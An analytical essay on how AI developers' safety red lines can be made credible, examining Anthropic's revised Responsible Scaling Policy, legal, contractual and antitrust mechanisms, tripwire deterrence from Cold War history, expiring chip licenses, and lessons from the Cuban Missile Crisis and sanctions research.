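Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models." The word "implicitly" was already a weakness because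 it left room to argue over what the company had promised.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with the narrower promises to delay, which depend on competitors. Anthropic now also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets. It will grade its own progress, and says it will try to avoid lowering a goal simply because it can't reach it.

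Anthropic gave three main reasons beyond the danger of falling behind careless rivals:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which was too little to show that the risk was high but enough to stop the company from arguing that it was low.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth.
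- No company could meet the strictest requirements alone. A RAND report judged that stopping the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic added that it could have kept the old structure by defining its higher safety levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. It also credited the old policy with some success. In May 2025 it activated the third level of safeguards, which include filters to block help with biological weapons, and it considered the burden reasonable. The promise therefore worked while the burden of keeping it was manageable, but Anthropic rewrote it when it expected that burden to rise steeply.

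The ambiguity also made it easier for the company to back down. Unless someone can show that a model has crossed a threshold, they can't show that the company broke its word. Changing the policy before a clear crossing was easier still, because the company could do so without violating it.

Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy by July 2026. The first added that the company might pause in cases its formal promises don't cover. Another gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's investors, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. The July version narrowed access to the complete reports from all staff with regular clearance to a group of at least 200. Some of these changes strengthen oversight and others weaken it, but outsiders can place little reliance on a promise that the company revises every month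 or two.

Other companies have also changed their policies. Stelling and colleagues found several revisions that made a company's commitments weaker or less specific. Companies often gave no justification, which makes it hard to tell a reasonable correction from a retreat.

### When rivals do not comply

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the level of risk has really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

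Such an escape clause can make a promise more believable. A company that pauses while rivals race ahead could lose its lead, and few people would expect it to accept that. If the promise applies only when rivals also hold back, *C* is lower and the company is more likely to keep its word. OpenAI's public acknowledgment is especially useful because outsiders would at least learn that the company had relaxed its promise. Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads has no such escape clause.

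Such a clause has a drawback when every company has one. If five companies each have an independent 90 percent chance of holding to the line, the chance that all five will hold to it is only 59 percent. Otherwise, at least one company will lapse, which could release the rest. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry's standards slip together.

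### The criticism of November 2026

Anthropic lost some trust immediately after its February decision. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. Many expected Anthropic to keep making some effort as long as it didn't interfere much with business. This looks like the reputational damage that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo describe, though Press might reply that these observers were simply judging the company's current interests correctly.

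A larger protest came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to build it first. It also says Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and is "not a safe AI company." *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organizers specifically objected that the February rewrite dropped the company's unilateral commitments to pause.

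The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) went further and said Anthropic had abandoned its promises to pause unsafe development. The organizers' version is more accurate, because Anthropic kept some conditional promises to delay. The word "quietly" is also unfair, because the company published the new policy with a long explanation.

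The institute's criticism of Anthropic's warnings is stronger. Its chair, Max Tegmark, accuses the company of telling the public that self-improving AI could escape control while describing it to investors as a competitive advantage. A warning is more believable when giving it hurts the speaker, so outsiders can infer much less from one that also attracts investment.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of MIRI (So8res, 2026) acknowledged that it is hard to know whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology more safely than others would. Soares argued that a company that takes on this responsibility must also do everything in its power to change the circumstances that seem to force it to race.

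*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week. Yet Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion, the most of any public offering, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Nobody can know what the shares would have sold for if the company had kept its old promise, but investors evidently didn't see the change as a serious problem. The signatories also objected for different reasons. Some wanted AI development to slow down, while others, such as Guillaume Verdon, founded or joined a movement to speed it up. As Snyder and Borghard found with voters, many critics probably cared more about what the company was doing than about whether its actions matched its earlier words.

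In an essay on 30 November defending Anthropic's strategy, Amodei wrote that the company had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to act on its mission, which amounts to a claim of sunk costs. Recruits might also punish a broken promise. According to Amodei, many choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and rival companies take an interest in the practice once candidates tell them so. If that is right, a company that abandoned its promises would have more trouble hiring, which could hurt it more than a critical open letter.

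Amodei still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but added that if Anthropic stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop." Outsiders cannot observe the trigger for this promise because it depends on what the company's leaders believe.

### Was the delay a costly signal?

The essay accompanied a decision to delay training Anthropic's latest model by at least six weeks. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports that Amodei said the company would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior fits human values and intent. No particular incident prompted the delay, and its purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety."

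By the logic of sunk costs, Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model is evidence that it cares about safety only if a company that cared little about safety would have refused to delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, so a company that cared only about its share price could have made the same announcement. The delay may still have reduced Anthropic's technical lead, which share prices don't measure directly, though six weeks is short.

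The delay is also weak evidence of what Anthropic would do at a red line. Amodei did not tie it to a particular event, so nobody can tell what would cause another delay or a longer one.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction but proposed a signal that required a much greater sacrifice. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, research would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Such a pause would easily satisfy Fearon's logic, because a country that was indifferent to the danger would hardly give up months of its lead. But it would persuade Beijing only if it came with inspections.

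Calls for restraint that require little sacrifice are also open to doubt when they come from a company that is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position suits the leader, so its support for one reveals little about how much it would sacrifice.

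### Law and contracts

A company that wants outsiders to believe its promise to pause needs to make breaking that promise expensive. Suppose a pause would cost the company $5 billion, and it values the added safety at $2 billion. It will pause only if breaking the promise would cost it more than $3 billion.

Existing law falls far short of that. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company can also escape a promise by rewriting its framework first, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Worse, fining companies for breaking voluntary promises gives them a reason to promise less. A statute that set the line would avoid both problems, because companies could neither choose the line nor move it.

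Anthropic's stock market listing adds some legal pressure, since shareholders can sue over false statements. But a company can usually protect itself by warning investors that its policies may change, and many of the same shareholders would lose money from a pause.

Contracts can attach larger sums to a promise. A company could agree to forfeit a deposit if it started a major training run without an outside auditor's approval, or a cloud provider could reserve the right to cut off the company's computing power. The choice of partner matters because a cloud provider earns money while the training continues and would be tempted to waive its rights. A charity that would receive the deposit has a strong incentive to enforce the contract, but it might also make false accusations, so a neutral party would have to judge whether a violation had occurred. American courts also tend to refuse to enforce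 a contractual penalty far larger than the other party's likely loss, so the company would do better to hand over the money in advance, under terms that already specify who gets it.

### Outside boards

A board can tie a company's hands if its members do not profit from continuing the work and have the power to stop it. Most AI companies have little oversight of this kind. Stelling and colleagues found that it was often unclear who had the final say over a pause, and seven of the twelve companies they studied scored zero on involving internal auditors.

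Anthropic has gone further than most by requiring both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report if the company justifies going ahead largely on the ground that rivals are creating similar risks anyway. This makes the most tempting excuse harder to use. But the trust only has to be consulted when the company changes the policy itself, so it can't stop the board from removing the requirement. Giving the trust a veto over any change that weakens a commitment would fix this.

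A board with formal power may still be unable to use it under pressure. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him but could not withstand the reaction. The same could happen to a board that ordered a long pause against the wishes of staff and investors. That board would be in a stronger position if a regulator or a binding contract supported the order.

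### Joint commitments and the antitrust problem

The main reason companies give for not pausing is that their rivals would carry on. A joint commitment by several companies addresses this, because each would lose less by stopping if the others stopped too. Each company would also have competitors who would notice a breach and have a motive to expose it.

American antitrust law is an obstacle to an agreed slowdown because it forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. Within a week, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal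 agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

On the public facts, the subscribers' case looks weak. The law prohibits agreements, not decisions companies make separately, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that parallel behavior alone isn't enough to sustain such a claim. But the suit may still discourage cooperation, since a company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damages. Vague support for a slowdown is fairly safe legally, while a precise agreement with dates, limits and penalties would be far more believable but also much easier to attack in court.

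A safety motive may not be a defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not allow competitors to decide that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow their research for safety's sake would face a similar objection. A court would also refuse to enforce an illegal agreement, so the companies would take on legal risk without gaining a binding promise.

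Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said safety work doesn't have to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it safer to share test results or agree on how to measure progress. It would probably not protect a private agreement to stop training, because guidance doesn't bind the courts or private plaintiffs.

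Companies can coordinate more safely through the government. They may lobby together for a law that limits all of them, since antitrust law generally protects joint petitions to the government. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they join government-sponsored voluntary agreements for national defense, though officials would have to decide that pacing AI research qualified. Either way, a public authority would help set the line, and a company could not abandon it just by publishing a new policy.

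## Using tripwires: what small forces do and do not deter

A declarer can also try to make a threat believable by putting people in the target's way. During the Cold War, the United States, Britain and France kept up to 12,000 troops in West Berlin, a city surrounded by East Germany. The troops could not have held the city against the Soviet army. Schelling asked what such a garrison could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He thought that once the Soviets had killed American soldiers, any American government would have to respond.

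Strategists call such a garrison a tripwire force. It is too small to stop an attack, but it stands where an attacker would have to fight it. Fearon counted it as a way of tying hands, because the deaths would make it harder for the defender to back down. Its 12,000 troops also cost far less than an army that could defend the city.

### Two objections

In *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough*, Poast and Reiter (2021) doubt that small forces deter much. Their first objection is that the deaths of troops may not lead to a wider war. American troops left Lebanon in 1984 and Somalia in 1994, within months of losing soldiers there. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people, and President Roosevelt did not retaliate. But the troops in Lebanon and Somalia were not guarding an ally against invasion, so their withdrawal is only indirect evidence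 about a garrison like Berlin's.

Their other objection is that an attacker may expect a response and still think it can win before it arrives. The soldiers' deaths make it harder for the defender to back down, but if the attacker has quickly taken the territory and dug in, carrying out the threat means fighting a longer and bloodier war to get it back.

The best evidence for this comes from Korea. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there might be 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September the North Koreans estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained. Stalin approved the invasion the following spring, after Kim promised victory within days. When reports of American casualties arrived in June, Stalin urged Kim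 to finish sooner.

Much else had changed in that year. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb and the Communists had won the civil war in China, both of which made the invasion look less risky. Stalin's refusal in 1949 is also ambiguous, because 20,000 American soldiers could have deterred him either by their ability to fight or by the prospect that their deaths would draw the United States into the war. He worried then that the Americans would interfere if fighting broke out, which fits Schelling's argument about as well as Poast and Reiter's. His approval in 1950 is stronger evidence for Poast and Reiter, because he knew that some Americans were still in the South and approved the invasion anyway. The United States intervened within a week of the invasion, which shows that an attacker can be undeterred even when the defender will respond.

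Britain had no troops in Belgium in 1914, so this case is hypothetical. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could mobilize, so it needed to take the Belgian fortress city of Liège almost immediately. The Belgian chief of staff had estimated that holding Liège would take 60,000 troops, but only 25,000 were there when the Germans attacked. German generals already expected Britain to enter the war, so a few British soldiers at the border would not have threatened them with anything new. A large British force at Liège might have delayed the Germans enough to ruin their plan. But Belgium was neutral and would have struggled to justify admitting one, and Germany might have changed its plan or attacked earlier in response.

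Poast and Reiter also dispute Schelling's own example. Declassified records contain no sign that Moscow intended to invade West Berlin, even in the crises of 1948–49 and 1958–61, and they conclude that the garrison had no attack to deter. That conclusion goes a little too far, because Soviet leaders had no reason to plan an invasion if they took it for granted that one would mean war with the United States. The records are better evidence that the garrison failed to prevent steps that did not require shooting Americans. The Soviet Union blocked the land routes to the city in 1948, and East Germany built a wall around West Berlin in 1961.

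Three cases can't support a general rule, especially when one is hypothetical. Korea and Belgium are also limited as evidence because both attackers wanted a whole country, which Altman would classify as brute force rather than a fait accompli. An attacker that has decided on a full-scale war has already accepted killing soldiers. A tripwire should work better against an attacker that wants a small gain without bloodshed, but neither case tests that.

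### What the public would support

Schelling's argument depends partly on public anger, which survey experiments can measure. In one described in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018), Steven Ward and Paul Musgrave showed 1,200 participants five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. They randomly varied 15 features, including how many American troops were in the victim's territory, and measured how each changed support for intervening.

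| Feature of the scenario | Change in support, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A few thousand American troops present, rather than none | +3 |
| Tens of thousands present, rather than none | +3 |
| An alliance treaty with the victim | +5 |
| Even odds of success, rather than near certainty | −6 |
| Probable failure, rather than near certain success | −15 |
| Several thousand American casualties expected, rather than several hundred | −8 |
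| More than 10,000 expected, rather than several hundred | −17 |

Schelling was right that a small force would raise support for intervention as much as a large one, but neither raised it much. An attacker that could make intervention look likely to fail would reduce support by five times as much as the troops had added.

Nobody had attacked the American troops in these scenarios, so the experiment left out the central part of Schelling's argument. Musgrave and Ward tested that part in two further experiments, reported in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021). Attacks on the troops increased support for escalation only modestly, and the responses looked more like a wish for revenge than concern for the country's reputation. Revenge is a weak basis for a commitment to an ally, because a single air strike might satisfy it without recovering any territory.

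Support also seems to depend on how specific the question is. In July 2025 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 82 percent of Americans would support using troops if someone invaded an ally, compared with 62 percent if Russia invaded Poland and 55 percent if it invaded one of the Baltic states. *Extended Deterrence Dilemmas in the Grey Zone* used survey experiments and crisis simulations to study a limited Russian incursion in the Baltics, and found considerable reluctance to respond with force.

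These are answers to hypothetical questions, and a president might act before public opinion had formed or might shape it. The answers still undermine the claim that a few deaths would leave a government no choice.

### Forces stationed abroad

Researchers have used statistics to test whether countries with American troops in or near them face fewer challenges. *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* (Frederick, Watts and colleagues, 2020), a RAND report, examines pairs of states that could plausibly have fought each other, with one observation per pair for each year from 1950 to 2010. Only 115 of the 66,602 observations involved a war, so the report relies mostly on lesser disputes, from threats to border clashes. It relates each year's disputes to the American forces present the year before, which reduces the risk of counting troops that arrived because of the dispute.

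Heavy ground forces, such as armored units, had the clearest deterrent effect. A country with about 100,000 of these troops nearby had roughly half the risk of a serious dispute. Countries hosting light ground forces, the closest match to a tripwire force, had more disputes. That result comes almost entirely from Japan, so it is poor evidence that small garrisons generally provoke attacks. The benefit of heavy forces inside an ally's borders also comes largely from one country, West Germany, although the benefit of having them nearby appears across more countries.

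In the working paper *Being There*, Gartzke and Kagotani (2017) come close to the opposite conclusion about where troops are stationed. They measured how quickly American spending on troops in each allied country grew compared with the federal budget. As that measure rose from its lowest to its highest values, the predicted share of the ally's rivals that started a dispute fell from 25 to 9 percent. As the same measure rose for forces near the ally but outside it, the predicted share rose from 13 to 65 percent.

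The first of those effects is smaller than it sounds, because the measure has a very wide range. A 100-point increase, which could mean that spending in one ally doubled while the budget stayed the same, lowered the odds of a dispute by only about 9 percent. The two studies also measured different things: RAND counted the types of forces present, while Gartzke and Kagotani tracked changes in spending. Neither study is a safe guide to where troops should be until someone reconciles the two.

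Neither study offers much support for Schelling's mechanism. RAND found no clear benefit from light forces. Gartzke and Kagotani think troops on an ally's soil do deter, but because stationing them there shows which allies a government with a limited budget cares about most, not because the troops would force it to fight. In Fearon's terms, they see the garrison as a sunk cost.

### When a small force can help

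Slack (2018) makes the best case for tripwires in *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, arguing that they deter conventional war under two conditions. The defender's population must be nationalistic enough to demand a response when a foreign army kills its soldiers, which Slack thinks is true of practically every modern state. The defender must also be able to send a larger force afterward. Slack thinks Britain lacked that ability in 1974, when Turkey invaded Cyprus despite the British troops there.

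The second condition brings Slack's position fairly close to Poast and Reiter's. Both accept that the larger force matters and disagree mainly about whether an attacker will expect it to arrive in time. Slack also accepts that a determined attacker will turn to methods that don't trigger the tripwire, as happened in Berlin.

Altman calls tripwires "often the best policy tool" for deterring faits accomplis. He notes that China might occupy outposts in the Spratly Islands without firing a shot while severe weather kept their garrisons away. He considers the absence of Japanese troops on the disputed Senkaku Islands a serious vulnerability for the same reason. A dozen soldiers could not defend an island, but China would have to capture or kill them to take it, so it would lose the bloodless option that makes a small land grab attractive.

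Altman also warns that sending the troops can itself be a provocation, and that it matters whose troops they are. An ally's soldiers may not be enough to bring in the United States, while sending American soldiers may not be worth the risk.

### The other meaning of "tripwire"

Writers on AI policy usually use "tripwire" to mean a test result that should prompt a developer to act. Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) uses the word roughly this way, for abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. In red-line terms, this kind of tripwire is a trigger, which shows that a model has reached the line but doesn't commit anyone to a response. Anthropic could therefore declare its threshold met in November without having decided how to respond.

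The closer parallel to the Berlin garrison is something that a company would have to remove, override or break to cross the line. This would help against salami tactics, because if one of the small steps required the company to lock out an inspector, someone would have to decide to do it and other people would notice.

Outside evaluators do not yet serve as a tripwire. The groups now working inside OpenAI can observe some of its work, but the company could automate the rest of its research without obstructing them. They would be more like a garrison if each major training run needed their approval, because the company would then have to overrule them to go ahead.

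Altman's question about whose troops form the tripwire also applies to assessors. If OpenAI ended its arrangement with them, they could complain publicly, but that would not commit a government to act. Government inspectors would be a stronger tripwire if the law made it an offense to exclude them. To meet Slack's condition about follow-on forces, the regulator would also need the legal power and the staff to act within days. Inspectors from a rival state would have the strongest backing, but their hosts would probably suspect them of spying.

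### Responses that start by themselves

Legislators can try to remove the declarer's choice by passing a law that requires a response. A 1994 US law obliged the president to impose sanctions on almost any country, other than the established nuclear powers, that tested a nuclear bomb, and gave him no general power to waive them. India tested anyway in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. President Clinton imposed the sanctions promptly. But Congress could still change the law. By July it had exempted financing for food exports, which mattered to American farmers, and in October it allowed the president to waive many of the other penalties.

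The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, by contrast, let a participant trigger the return of United Nations sanctions by formally complaining that Iran was violating the agreement. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia or China could not block them with a veto. The process still depended on a participant choosing to complain, and although Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent in 2021, Britain, France and Germany did not start the process until August 2025. The sanctions returned that September.

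An automatic response can deter with a smaller penalty. In the earlier example, where the declarer detected half of all crossings, the penalty had to be more than five times the gain. If every detected crossing led to the penalty, it would only have to be more than twice the gain. But false alarms would also trigger the response. If three in ten companies that had complied were penalized, the penalty would again have to exceed five times the gain, so automation would not have reduced the penalty needed. Automatic penalties are therefore much better suited to a yes-or-no event, such as starting a large training run without approval, than to a trigger as hard to measure as Anthropic's.

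### Devices that slow the violator

Under all of these arrangements, the violator can continue until someone stops it. The evidence on troops suggests that forces deter better when they can at least delay an attack. The equivalent for AI research is control over something the research needs, most obviously computing power.

Engineers could build chips that stop after a set amount of work unless they receive a new license. A regulator that objected to a company's research would only have to withhold the renewal, and the company would have to get around the lock to continue. The length of the license limits how far a violator could get. If a company began improving its models at five times its old pace immediately after receiving a new license, a 30-day license would allow up to five months' worth of progress at the old pace, and a 90-day license would allow up to fifteen.

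A delay is useful only if someone acts during it. If the regulator is as slow as the European Commission has been over the Hugging Face break-in, a violator could recover from a two-week interruption long before anyone imposed a lasting penalty. An expired license has an advantage here because it stays expired until the regulator renews it.

The table sorts the main proposals by what they would do to a company that crossed the line.

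| Device | What a crossing leads to | Effect on the research itself |
|---|---|---|
| A capability threshold in a company's own policy | The company decides how to respond | None until it does |
| Assessors who only observe | They may notice and report it | None |
| A duty to report serious risks to the government | Officials learn of the risk | None until they or a court act |
| A deposit held by a neutral party | The company loses the money | None, though crossing costs more |
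| A cloud provider's right to cut off computing power | The provider decides whether to use it | Stops work on that provider's machines |
| Training runs that cannot start without an outsider's digital key | The company must obtain the key or break the lock | Blocks large runs on the locked machines |
| Chip licenses that expire | The regulator withholds the renewal | Stops the licensed chips when the current license ends |

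The devices in the first four rows may be enough to keep a company that intends to obey the law from drifting across the line. They would do little to deter a company that expected to gain a decisive lead before anyone could react, which was roughly Stalin's calculation in 1950. To deter that company, the declarer would need one of the last three devices.

Those three also have weaknesses. Chips already in use have no such locks, and a company with enough of them could carry on without a license. A determined state might also disable the locks on chips it holds. Mistakenly refusing to renew a compliant laboratory's license could interrupt harmless research or services that customers rely on, so the regulator would face heavy pressure to renew every license without looking closely. It could reduce that pressure by licensing only the largest training clusters and keeping customer services on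 separate machines. But a company could then move some of its research onto the customer machines, so inspectors would have to check those as well.

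## Stating the threat and responding to a violation

Even a regulator that can lock a company's chips must decide how to word its threat and what to demand if the company crosses the line anyway. Altman studied both choices in the Cuban Missile Crisis, where he identified eleven red lines. He used declassified records from both sides, including White House tapes, minutes of Soviet leadership meetings and diplomatic cables, to check whether leaders reasoned as theories of deterrence assume.

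Altman found that declarers often do best when they are clear about what they forbid and leave the consequences open, which qualifies the popular belief that a red line should contain no ambiguity. He also argues that a violator fears retaliation for a short time after crossing a line, and that a declarer who moves quickly can give up the punishment in exchange for concessions. This qualifies another popular belief, that a declarer who fails to punish a violation loses its credibility.

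### Writing the warning of 4 September

*The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) contains transcripts of the meetings at which Kennedy and his advisers wrote the first warning about Cuba. The State Department drafted an objection to any "significant offensive capability" on the island. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, pointed out that Cuba already had 16 Soviet MiG fighters, which critics could call offensive. He also worried that Congress would use the statement to press the president to act before the administration had a plan.

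Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, wanted the warning to name surface-to-surface missiles because he thought being explicit would make it harder for the Soviets to install them. Secretary of State Dean Rusk feared that naming them would cause a panic. He preferred general language, which would let Moscow hold back without losing prestige. Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon said he didn't know what an offensive weapon was and predicted that the Soviets would argue about it.

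Kennedy's statement was close to the mixture Altman recommends. It named ground-to-ground missiles, Soviet bases and organized combat forces, and used a phrase of Rusk's for the open-ended consequence. Kennedy cut a reference to the Monroe Doctrine, the American warning to European powers to stay out of the hemisphere, because he foresaw endless argument over what would violate it. But he kept "other significant offensive capability" as a catch-all. That phrase made another dispute possible after the missile settlement, when Washington insisted that the Soviet Il-28 bombers in Cuba were offensive too. Khrushchev did not agree to remove them until 20 November.

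The vague consequence also hid a disagreement among Kennedy's advisers. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said that from a preliminary analysis he felt the United States would not have to act even if nuclear missiles arrived. Rusk thought it would. To make a precise threat, they would have had to settle the question that afternoon. Leaving it open let Kennedy issue the warning at once, but he and his advisers then had to work out a response in six days in October.

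The failure of Kennedy's 4 September warning is weak evidence against its wording. Soviet missiles were already on their way to Cuba, so the warning came too late to deter the decision to send them, and Khrushchev would have had to call off the operation to comply.

The clear demand was still useful afterward. In his 22 October address, Kennedy (1962) recalled the distinction he had drawn between ground-to-ground and antiaircraft missiles. He then quoted the Soviet government's 11 September assurance that its arms in Cuba were purely defensive, and called it false. If he had warned only against "threatening behavior," Moscow could have disputed whether it had violated the warning.

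Kennedy drew another line with the naval quarantine, and this time he was much more specific about the first consequence. American ships would turn back any vessel carrying offensive weapons. He left open what would happen if the missiles already in Cuba stayed there. On 25 October the Navy hailed a Soviet tanker, the *Bucharest*, and let it continue without boarding it. Kennedy could let the tanker through because his line covered weapons, not fuel, and doing so gave Khrushchev more time to decide.

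Altman restricts his advice about clear demands to lines that don't follow an obvious boundary. Everyone understands a line that follows a national border, for example, without a declaration. Few limits on AI research follow such a boundary, so whoever sets them needs to spell them out.

### The days after a violation

On 27 October a Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had planned to attack the missile site responsible if this happened. The president did not order the attack, and that evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

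*Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (Dobrynin, 1962) shows how Washington used the threat of a punishment it had not carried out. Robert Kennedy said that the president was under strong pressure to return fire, and that doing so could start a chain reaction. He asked Moscow to halt work on the bases and make the missiles unusable under international control. In return, the United States would lift the quarantine and promise not to invade Cuba. It would also remove its missiles from Turkey within four or five months, provided nobody announced it.

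Robert Kennedy asked Dobrynin for an answer within a day. According to Dobrynin, Kennedy called this "a request, and not an ultimatum." In his own memorandum, Kennedy (1962) recalled warning of "drastic consequences" if Moscow did not commit itself by then. Each man was writing for his own government and had reason to make the exchange sound softer or harsher than it was. Both accounts include the deadline, and Khrushchev accepted the terms the next day.

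A declarer who finds full enforcement too expensive can get larger concessions by bargaining early, before the violator comes to doubt the threat. Suppose a penalty would cost the violator $10 billion, and in the first week the violator sees a 40 percent chance that the declarer will impose it. The violator should then be willing to make concessions worth up to $4 billion to remove the threat. If nothing has happened after two months and the violator puts the chance at 5 percent, it should concede no more than $500 million.

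The declarer also has to know about the violation. Kennedy had no early chance to bargain over the Soviet troops in Cuba because his intelligence agencies had badly undercounted them. Most of the troops eventually left, which Altman attributes more to Moscow's worsening relations with Castro than to American threats.

One crisis is weak evidence for a general rule, and fear of nuclear war may have made both leaders unusually willing to settle. Altman acknowledges that American brinkmanship and the concession over Turkey also contributed. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023), a review of the historical literature, describes the outcome as a dangerous draw that was partly due to luck.

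The Soviet Union broke a red line and obtained a US promise not to invade Cuba and the removal of US missiles from Turkey. If violators usually gain something in the settlement, others have a reason to cross the line to bargain.

### What the sanctions data add

Economic sanctions offer a much larger sample. Altman cites figures from *The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, 1971–2000* (Morgan, Bapat and Krustev, 2009) showing that governments that threatened sanctions were specific about their demands in 74 percent of cases and about the consequences in 47 percent. Threats with specific demands succeeded more often.

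The two percentages describe what governments do, which may not be what works best. Governments also choose when to be specific. A precise demand is easier to state about a tariff than about a neighbor's foreign policy, and a target may find the tariff easier to give up. In the updated dataset described in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014), 672 of the 1,412 cases concern only trade.

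The measure of clarity is also crude. Coders read a summary of each case and marked the offending behavior as "clear" or "ambiguous." They included a case only if the government making the threat had identified the behavior it objected to, so the data exclude the vaguest warnings.

Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, tested 18 other explanations of success by running a statistical model for every possible combination of them, 262,143 in all. Only the involvement of an international institution and severe costs to the target were reliably associated with success for both threats and imposed sanctions. They did not test clarity, so its apparent benefit might shrink or disappear in a similar analysis. The figures are consistent with Altman's advice but provide only weak evidence for it.

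### Limits left unclear

Two American statements are often cited as warnings against vagueness. In January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson described a defensive perimeter in the Pacific that included Japan and the Philippines but left out South Korea. North Korea invaded the South five months later. In July 1990 the American ambassador to Iraq, April Glaspie, told Saddam Hussein that Washington had no opinion on disputes between Arab states, such as Iraq's with Kuwait. Iraq invaded Kuwait eight days later.

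Neither statement clearly caused the invasion that followed. Stalin's decision on Korea depended more on the departure of American troops and on changes elsewhere in Asia. Acheson had also said that countries outside the perimeter could look to the United Nations for help if attacked. Glaspie urged a peaceful settlement, and captured Iraqi records show that Saddam already considered the United States hostile, so he may not have taken her remarks as permission.

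Still, the United States went to war over both countries without first telling the attacker plainly that it would, so it lost whatever deterrence a clear warning might have provided. A regulator makes the same mistake if it knows it would shut down a laboratory for a particular act but leaves that act off its published list.

### Threats that trap the declarer

A clear warning can make it riskier to do nothing if the other side ignores it. On 16 October 1962 Kennedy told his advisers that he should perhaps have said in September that he didn't care about missiles in Cuba. Because he had instead said he would not accept them, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger.

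The political scientist Scott Sagan calls this problem a commitment trap. *The Commitment Trap* (Sagan, 2000) examines the American policy of "calculated ambiguity" about whether the United States would answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. In 1996 Defense Secretary William Perry declined to specify the response in detail. Sagan accepted that such threats might make an attack less likely, but argued that if one came anyway, the president would feel compelled to use nuclear weapons to protect a reputation for keeping commitments.

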